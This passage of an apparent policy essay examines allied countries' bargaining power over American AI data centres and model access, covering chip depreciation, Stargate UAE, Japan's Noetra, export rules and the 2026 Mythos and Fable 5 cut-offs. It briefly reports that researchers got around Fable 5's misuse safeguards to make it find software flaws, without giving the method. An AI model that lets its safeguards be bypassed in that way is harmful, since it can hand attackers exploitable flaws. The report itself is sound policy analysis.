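Only the building and its power supply, about a third of the total cost, are fixed in place like a mine shaft. The table omits the AI models because the company can delete the copy on the site and run the same model elsewhere. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), cites Bank of America research that puts equipment at about 80 percent of the cost, which would leave only a fifth fixed to the ground.

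According to the Carnegie paper, companies replace chips and servers every three to six years. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so old ones lose value even if they still run. The paper's financial model assumes they last four years. If the equipment on the 200 MW campus lost its value evenly over that time and the buildings kept theirs, the company would have $8.2 billion at stake on opening day and $4 billion three years later. The host's bargaining position is therefore strongest just after a delivery of chips and weaker shortly before the next one, when the company has less to lose and the host wants the new chips.

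The American company may not own the building. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta sold 80 percent of Hyperion, a $30 billion data centre project, to an investment firm. Meta will rent the site from 2029 on five successive four-year leases. It can give up part of the campus at the end of each lease, but must then make up the difference if that part sells for less than a guaranteed amount. If an ally's pension funds owned such a campus without the guarantee, they would bear the sunk costs, and the American tenant could leave at the end of a lease without compensating them.

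### Would a host keep its side of the deal?

The self-enforcement condition compares a host's agreed payments with the value of a seized asset that yields less each year. If chips last n years on average, a seized data centre without replacements keeps roughly 1 − 1/n of the previous year's yield. The table again uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| Average chip life | Yield kept each year | Value of seizing, in first-year yields | Smallest yearly payment that holds, as a share of first-year yield |
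|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 67 percent | 2.5 | 25 percent |
| 4 years | 75 percent | 3.1 | 31 percent |
| 6 years | 83 percent | 4.0 | 40 percent |
| No wear (the mine) | 100 percent | 10.0 | 100 percent |

Short-lived chips make a data centre deal much easier to sustain than a mining deal, but data centres earn so much that tax revenue alone may not be enough to deter a host from seizing one. In the Carnegie model, a 100 MW data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, or about $2.4 billion a year. If a host seized it and wary customers paid only half price, the host would take in $1.2 billion in the first year. With chips that last four years, the seizure would be worth about $3.7 billion before running costs. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save a data centre of this size more than half a billion dollars, which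 is a rough guide to the tax a host might collect if it didn't seize the data centre.

On these figures, the host needs about $3.2 billion in other benefits to leave the data centre alone. For a large economy, continued access to American chips and models would easily be worth that much. The sum is less than a tenth of one percent of the United Kingdom's annual output, so a British threat to seize a data centre just to get better terms would be hard to believe. The threat would be more believable if the American side had already cut off Britain's access, because Britain would have less to lose.

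A host could also cut the power without taking over the data centre. The damage would depend on whether the chips had arrived. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay before opening costs a 100 MW American data centre $543 million over its life. Companies usually install the chips, their largest expense, last, so they can often postpone that spending during a delay. Once the chips are running, a year without power would cost up to $2.4 billion in revenue, partly offset by savings on electricity, and the chips would keep ageing. The hostage effect applies here, but it lasts only if new chips arrive every few years.

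### How little computing power allies host

The European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's advanced AI computing power in 2025 and the United States had about three-quarters, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI data centres in operation.

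The paper attributes much of this to speed. It estimates that a data centre takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, compared with 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The EU announced a programme of "AI gigafactories" in February 2025 but, as Brookings notes, did not open the tender until 30 July 2026.

Hosts gain tax revenue and some jobs. They can also require American companies to work with local partners and keep certain data in the country, and can run military AI under their own control. The Carnegie paper adds, in line with Vernon's argument, that a government can regulate and negotiate with a company more easily once the company has sunk capital in its country. It compares data centre hosts to OPEC's oil exporters. Even a single-digit share of the world's computing power might give a group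 of hosts real influence if they could credibly threaten to take it offline.

The comparison with oil has weaknesses. Oil left in the ground does not deteriorate, whereas an idle chip loses value. That loss strengthens the host's bargaining position if an American company owns the chip, but not if the host's own firms do. A data centre in an allied country may also serve mainly local customers, since privacy laws and the need for quick responses are among the reasons to build there. Switching it off would then hurt the ally's hospitals and businesses first.

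A campus that trains models for use around the world would give its host country more leverage, but Washington has good reason to keep such campuses at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes the clusters planned for the Gulf as strategic American assets in a volatile region. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of the article, published under the same title, warns that relying too much on foreign sites could give host countries long-term leverage.

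### Abu Dhabi's campus

The UAE is not an American treaty ally, but it has gone furthest in offering to host American data centres. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with 25 times the capacity of the one Van Nieuwerburgh priced. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42, the UAE's national AI company, would lead a consortium with American partners to build it. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to run. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected date for the cluster's first 200 MW.

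The UAE will therefore bear much of the sunk cost. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. If Washington blocked the chip shipments, the UAE might have power stations with too few customers.

Large shipments of AI chips to the Gulf require both an intergovernmental agreement and investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. The US did not let the UAE buy advanced chips in large quantities until July 2026, fourteen months after the campus was unveiled. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal story, says the permission followed the UAE's active help in the American military campaign in the Middle East. If so, offering land and electricity had not been enough to get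 permission.

The UAE may also gain influence as an investor. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A company that expects to raise more money there has a reason to stay on good terms with the UAE even after its chips become obsolete.

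Vernon's two-party model also leaves out a third country that can destroy the investment that gives the host its leverage. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. By one estimate in the Carnegie paper, $100 million of war insurance cover in the Gulf costs $5 million, nineteen times what it had before. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the UAE has since been revising the campus. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites.

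In the Carnegie model, a data centre in the UAE was worth 3.5 percent more before the war than the same one in the United States. With a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, it would be worth 1.7 percent less. A longer war would make it worth 7.8 percent less. Safer allies could use this to attract companies, if they could build faster.

### Japan's Noetra cluster

Japan is trying to own its computing power through Noetra, its project to develop AI for robots and factories. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda own most of the company running it. NVIDIA (2026) says the project's 27,500 chips will be its Rubin GPUs and the cluster will have 140 MW of capacity. Noetra will share its trained models broadly with Japanese developers and companies, which can adapt them for their own use, and no American company could take the models back.

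The Japanese government has promised up to ¥1 trillion, about $6 billion, between 2026 and 2030. But according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*, only the first two years of funding are firm, and later money depends on annual reviews. Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley expects each chip to cost $55,000. At that price, the main processors alone would cost about $1.5 billion.

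| | Stargate UAE | Noetra |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 1,000 MW | 140 MW |
| Who builds it | G42, with American partners | Japanese companies |
| Who controls the chips | OpenAI and Oracle run the cluster | Noetra |
| Main users | OpenAI and its customers | Japanese model developers and industry |
| US permission to ship chips | Required | Not generally required for Japan, but limits apply to serving Chinese companies |

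Owning the cluster protects Japan from an American operator that wants to leave, but Japan remains exposed to decisions by Nvidia and the US government. If the chips last four years on average, Noetra will need about 6,900 replacements a year to keep the cluster at full capacity. Washington could restrict each delivery. Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly stockpile advanced chips and support Asian manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung. A stockpile would delay the effects of a restriction, but stored chips also become outdated. Models that need less computing power would allow more work to be done with each chip.

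### Export licences after the host has built

The United States extended its licence requirements for advanced AI chips to the Gulf in 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally withdrew most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

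The new rule restores licence requirements for three groups of countries, which have included the UAE, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In those five, qualifying companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence, so local owners face a restriction that these American competitors don't. This favours American ownership, which also exposes more American investment to the host government's power.

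A separate restriction applies worldwide, including in Japan. Exporters need a licence if they know chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million on the US government's measure of chip performance, which about 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips would reach. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

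Suppose a Malaysian company built a data centre for Chinese customers before the rule. The money it spent on land, buildings and a grid connection is sunk, and it needs more American chips to stay competitive. Washington can now make it choose between those customers and its next delivery of chips. This is close to an obsolescing bargain, except that power passes to the chip supplier's government instead of the host government. Whether Washington has changed the terms is open to dispute, because the rule also includes claims about the legality of earlier arrangements, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

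Allies could face broader conditions. Tom's Hardware describes a March 2026 draft that would have required approval for shipments of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, even to 18 allied countries. A buyer of 200,000 or more would in effect also have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The November rule took a different approach, but the draft shows that Washington has considered making such investment a condition for large data centres on allied soil.

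### Exchanging secure sites for access

The Forethought essay proposes that middle powers build secure data centres with American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. It argues that the companies would gain too, since computing power abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with the US government.

Power and sites for data centres are scarce in the United States, which gives allies something to sell. In 2023 a new American power source waited five years on average for a grid connection, whereas in the early and mid-2000s the wait had been under two years. Legislators in several states, including Virginia and Georgia, have proposed bills to block new data centres. The Carnegie paper projects that AI data centres will need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. A company that lost a large foreign site during such a shortage might need years to replace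 it.

Most allies cannot yet offer the speed that companies want. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth among the ten countries in the Carnegie model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India but still ahead of the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Australia and South Korea. Those last five countries need faster permits and grid connections before they have much bargaining power.

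The Carnegie figures can also be used to estimate how much an ally could ask for. Opening a year earlier is worth about 5.4 percent of a data centre's lifetime value. A 5 percent change in revenue changes that value by about 8.5 percent, so a year's head start is worth roughly 3 percent of revenue. For that head start, a company would therefore give up only about 3 MW of free computing power on a 100 MW site. It might more readily promise the ally a right to buy access at the market price. That promise costs the company little in normal times but becomes expensive when capacity runs short, which is when the ally would need it most.

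The company also can't promise what Washington may forbid. In June 2026, for example, a US order made Anthropic suspend two models. An ally would therefore also need a commitment from the US government. That commitment might be easier to get if the site also served American customers, because a shutdown would then hurt people Washington has to answer to. Even so, a host that interfered with the site would risk losing access to later chips and models, and the copy of a model already there would soon fall behind newer ones.

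Leicht recommends that countries instead protect themselves by buying frontier AI through several overlapping import deals and keeping weaker models under national control. This approach doesn't depend on seizing or shutting down anything, and it suits countries with little spare electricity.

An ally that hosts data centres could approve them in stages. It might connect the first 200 MW to the grid in return for access now, and make each later connection depend on continued access. Imperial Oil built its Canadian tar sands project in stages for much the same reason. Refusing the next connection would harm the ally less than cutting power to a working data centre, and would not require it to break a promise. The threat would work only while the company wanted to expand and could not do so faster elsewhere.

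## Access to American models, 2025 and 2026

People in allied countries mostly use American AI models over the internet, often from data centres in the United States that their own governments can't control. These users still incur sunk costs, because they build software and working habits around the models. In Mexico, the government found it harder to threaten foreign car makers once suppliers and workers depended on them. An ally's bargaining position could weaken in the same way if its hospitals, banks and armed forces come to depend on American models.

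### How switching costs build up

A switching cost is what a customer spends or loses by changing suppliers. Programmers who build software around one model have to retest it all with another. Staff have to learn which mistakes the new model tends to make and when to check its work. The supplier's system also accumulates information about the customer. Codex Security, a tool described in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), works from a detailed account of a team's code and how someone might attack it. In a defence system, a replacement model would also need security approval before it could handle classified data.

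Some customers may not know they depend on an American model. Under OpenAI's partner programme, security companies build its model into products they sell, and only those companies deal with OpenAI directly.

Suppose each year of use adds 15 to the cost of switching, while a quarter of the earlier total disappears because staff leave and old software needs rewriting anyway. After n years, switching costs

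60 × (1 − 0.75^n)

Lock-in is 15 after one year, 35 after three and 46 after five. It never exceeds 60, which is the yearly addition divided by the fraction that disappears each year. More than half of that maximum builds up in the first three years. AI may lower the maximum, since a tool that writes software can also adapt software to a different model. If that cut the yearly addition to 5, the maximum would fall to 20.

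After five years, the supplier could charge the customer up to 46 more than an equally good rival before the customer would save money by switching. A sudden cut-off would cost the customer more than a planned switch. If the customer lost 3 for every week without a working system and needed ten weeks to replace it, the total cost would be 76, made up of 46 for switching and 30 for the ten weeks.

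### Who got Mythos in spring 2026

Until 2026, as Leicht notes, American companies sold their best models with few restrictions to almost anyone who could pay. That changed on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic limited access to Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let participants repair important software first. Anthropic (2026) named eleven other partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to about 40 organisations that it did not name.

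Leicht writes that the first list included no foreign firms or governments. This fits the named partners, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, also got the model. It published an evaluation of the model in April, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The institute was testing the model, not using it to protect British hospitals. Leicht also calls the April model Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release until June.

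Anthropic soon proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, and the White House refused, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials feared misuse. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that they also doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work. An ally can therefore be denied access simply because an American agency wants the same chips.

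The White House's objection did not last long. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). At about the same time, it offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiations. This is the best evidence from that spring that a foreign government's bargaining worked, although Anthropic already wanted more partners.

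OpenAI also limited its most permissive security model. On 7 May it gave vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Leicht calls this model Daybreak, but that is the name of OpenAI's wider security programme. OpenAI included allied governments fairly quickly, and by 22 June it had agreed "trusted access" partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. For most defenders, however, trusted access means the ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals on security work.

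On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on government access to new models. Leicht describes it as giving the US government exclusive access for up to 30 days before public release. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes participation voluntary and does not authorise mandatory licences. Under the text, the 30 days come before a company releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose, so the public may have to wait longer. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the order covers, so an ally may be unable to predict which models it will have to wait for.

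### The June cut-off

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the company received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

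The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The administration said Anthropic had not taken the concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The table, based on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), shows when access returned.

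| Users | Model | Access returned |
|---|---|---|
| US organisations on a government-approved list | Mythos 5 | After approval on 26 June |
| Public users in the US and abroad | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | Mythos 5 | Still under discussion on 30 June |

The EU lost its access to Mythos within days of the offer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, published on 2 July 2026, said only that the EU would presumably regain access.

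Allies asked Washington to ease its controls on model access. When leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in France from 15 to 17 June, several delegations suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, which is consistent with allied pressure. But the first organisations to regain access were all American, which is hard to explain if allied pressure was decisive.

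A settlement between Anthropic and the US government explains more. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited new safeguards and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised officials more early access to important new models. Allied users benefited from these concessions, but their governments do not seem to have obtained them.

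Allies probably benefited from Americans losing Fable 5 too, because a cut-off that applied only to foreigners would have brought fewer complaints in the United States. Approved organisations regained access under the list of 26 June while foreign partners waited, and a company with better identity checks could make the same distinction from the first day of a cut-off.

The episode is a poor test of switching costs because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Few customers could have built much around it, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. The episode shows that Washington can cut allies off within hours, but not how much a cutoff would harm a country whose services had run on the same model for five years.

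Allies could not simply move to another American company either. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, described officials choosing which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) still questioned at the end of July whether the review process was really voluntary.

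### Are allies costly customers to lose?

Some politicians and writers think that wide adoption protects allies, because American companies won't want to lose their business. French President Emmanuel Macron argued at the G7 that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, also appealed to mutual interest, describing the EU as "becoming a leading market for the adoption of industrial AI" (The National, 2026).

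Others emphasise what allies would lose. In Newsday (2026), Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the June directive showed how vulnerable Europe and Canada would be without advanced models. Chatham House says that siding with the United States or China does not guarantee a country access to the best models in a crisis.

The earlier example can illustrate both effects. Cooperation was worth 100 a year, the ally's minimum was 30, the American minimum was 40, and an even split of the remaining 30 gave the ally 45. Suppose wide adoption raises the total to 140. The ally's minimum drops to 10 because its old systems are gone, and the American minimum drops to 35 because the companies would lose sales. The ally now gets 57.5, which is more than before but less than the 65 it would have received if neither minimum had changed. If the deal broke down, the ally would lose 47.5 a year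 instead of 15.

Adoption can leave the ally worse off in this example. The ally's minimum has fallen by 20 and the American minimum by only 5, so the ally gains only if adoption adds more than 15 to the total. If adoption added 10, the ally would end up with 42.5, less than before. An ally can get a better outcome by keeping alternatives ready as it adopts American AI, so that its minimum falls less.

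Anthropic's change of plan for Fable 5 suggests that companies short of computing power still care about customers who can leave, though Leicht doubts they would much miss a foreign one. Anthropic had planned to take the model out of its subscriptions, partly because it was short of capacity. From 20 July it instead included the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from China's Kimi 3, made the original plan untenable.

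Customers' ability to switch gave them some power over a company's prices, but it did not restrain the Commerce Department in June. Its directive covered every foreign customer, however much they spent, and Anthropic complied although it disagreed. American officials may care about lost sales in the long run, as Macron hopes, but they have little time to weigh those losses during a security scare. Mexico's government dealt with companies that wanted to keep selling there, while allies must also deal with an American government that can stop the sale.

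### Open-weight and domestic models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an ally a fallback. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best of them were about three months behind the best closed models.

How much a lag matters depends on the use. Leicht told Reed in a June 2026 interview that a few months might hardly matter in industrial research if a new product takes 24 months to reach production anyway. In cyber defence or financial trading, however, a model has to beat whatever an opponent is using. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A hospital that had to wait that long might face attackers with better tools than its own.

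Leicht also argues that a constant lag matters more as progress speeds up. If output grows at a yearly rate g, a country that is always L years ahead produces

(1 + g)^L

times as much as an otherwise identical country behind it. With growth of 3 percent a year, a three-month lead is worth 0.7 percent of output. If AI made output double every year, the same lead would be worth 19 percent.

A country can also build its own models. Macron said France would spend more on its AI industry in case international cooperation broke down, and the European Commission had already proposed a package to support European technology. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 meeting that democracies should aim to make the second most capable AI as well as the best. An ally could run such a model without an American company's permission, though it would probably still need American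 chips.

Leicht worries that governments will protect their domestic models from competition. If public bodies and then private firms have to buy local AI, they will have worse tools than foreign competitors and will need protection themselves. Computer users in Brazil had similar complaints when the country reserved its market for local computers. Leicht accepts that South Korea protected young industries successfully, but says this worked because it was growing faster than the countries it later competed with. His argument is weaker against a modest domestic model that a government keeps as a backup for essential services while everyone else buys the best model available.

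### A $500 billion allied lab

Leicht thinks the only sure protection for allies is a frontier model of their own. He estimates that a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia and Europe could together afford the $500 billion, but he doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share for a speculative model with no clear customers.

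The project would cost an average of $125 billion a year. Purely as insurance against a cut-off with a 10 percent annual chance, it would be worth the money only if a cut-off would cost the project's members more than $1.25 trillion. This calculation understates the project's value, because members could also use the model every day, sell access to it and get better terms from American companies.

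The laboratory would itself depend on the United States for chips. Leicht thinks it would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. At $55,000 each, they would take up about a third of the budget. Nvidia would probably welcome another large customer, but the US government would have to allow the exports. Leicht doubts that a government that restricted Fable 5 would help others build an equivalent it could not control.

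The laboratory would also need American coding tools at first, because developers now use them for much of the work of building a new model. Leicht suggests that it first build its own coding model, using American tools under a temporary exemption.

Allies building an AI laboratory would face a version of Vernon's problem, losing bargaining power as they spent money they could not recover. If they had spent $250 billion on buildings, staff and early training, and half the chips had still to arrive, Washington could demand concessions for the rest, because an unfinished laboratory would be of little use to them. They could reduce this risk by securing most of the chips before spending heavily on anything else, but such a large order would reveal their plans early. The United States could also retaliate over trade or military intelligence, and Leicht sees no remedy for that within AI policy.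 He thinks the project probably won't happen.

### Who could enforce a promise of access?

Allies have some promises of access, mostly from companies. Security teams can apply to join Project Glasswing at one of three levels, all of which now include the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has partnerships with allied governments. But these agreements protect an ally only if the company itself wants to withdraw access.

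Under the "trusted partners" scheme discussed at the G7, countries or companies would have dealt directly with Washington. Macron expected progress within weeks. In practice, American officials kept control of the lists. The June executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. When Lutnick approved the first organisations for Mythos 5, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that even American companies found the process unclear.

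American courts might offer allied users some protection. A US software company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June directive, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why the case was arguable. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely was not an export. But Congress was already considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, so a victory in court would protect them only until Congress changed the law.

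If no one can enforce a promise by the United States, an ally may do better to ask for one that the United States would lose little by keeping, such as notice before any non-emergency cut-off. In the earlier example, the customer lost 76 from an abrupt cut-off. Eight weeks' notice would reduce the loss to 52, because the customer would go only two weeks without a working system. The ally could shorten the interruption just as much without any promise from Washington by keeping a tested backup that could take over within two weeks.

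### Models that companies keep for themselves

A promise of equal treatment may be of little use if companies don't sell their best models. In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at leading AI companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The Forethought essay recommends that allies seek frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies. Anthropic or OpenAI could follow this recommendation and still withhold its best model from allies, as long as it did not sell the model to American companies either. It could then use the model to design better ones or to do research that it would otherwise have sold to customers. Comparisons between open-weight models and the best models on sale also omit these internal models, so an ally relying on open-weight models may be further behind than it appears.

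The US government would be in a better position than its allies. Anthropic has promised it early access to important new models, staff to work with its testers and a large amount of computing power for joint research. An ally that wanted equal treatment would have to ask for all of this, which is much more than the same terms as an American bank.

The UK has come closest to this through its AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. In late September the White House asked American companies to stop giving the institute new models before release, saying the United States should test American models first. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. By 11 October Washington had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*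 (The Straits Times, 2026).

It is hard to tell whether British pressure brought about the reversal. The institute does have something to offer, because its testers can find weaknesses that a company and its own government have missed. This advantage may not last, because the United States could train more testers of its own, and the UK can keep it only if it continues to get access to new models.

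An ally could also bargain for the results of an internal model's work instead of the model itself. By June, Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anyone who installs the repaired versions benefits, including hospitals in countries that never had access to the model. A company could share repairs like these without releasing the model, but it would have much less reason to share a new drug or chip design.
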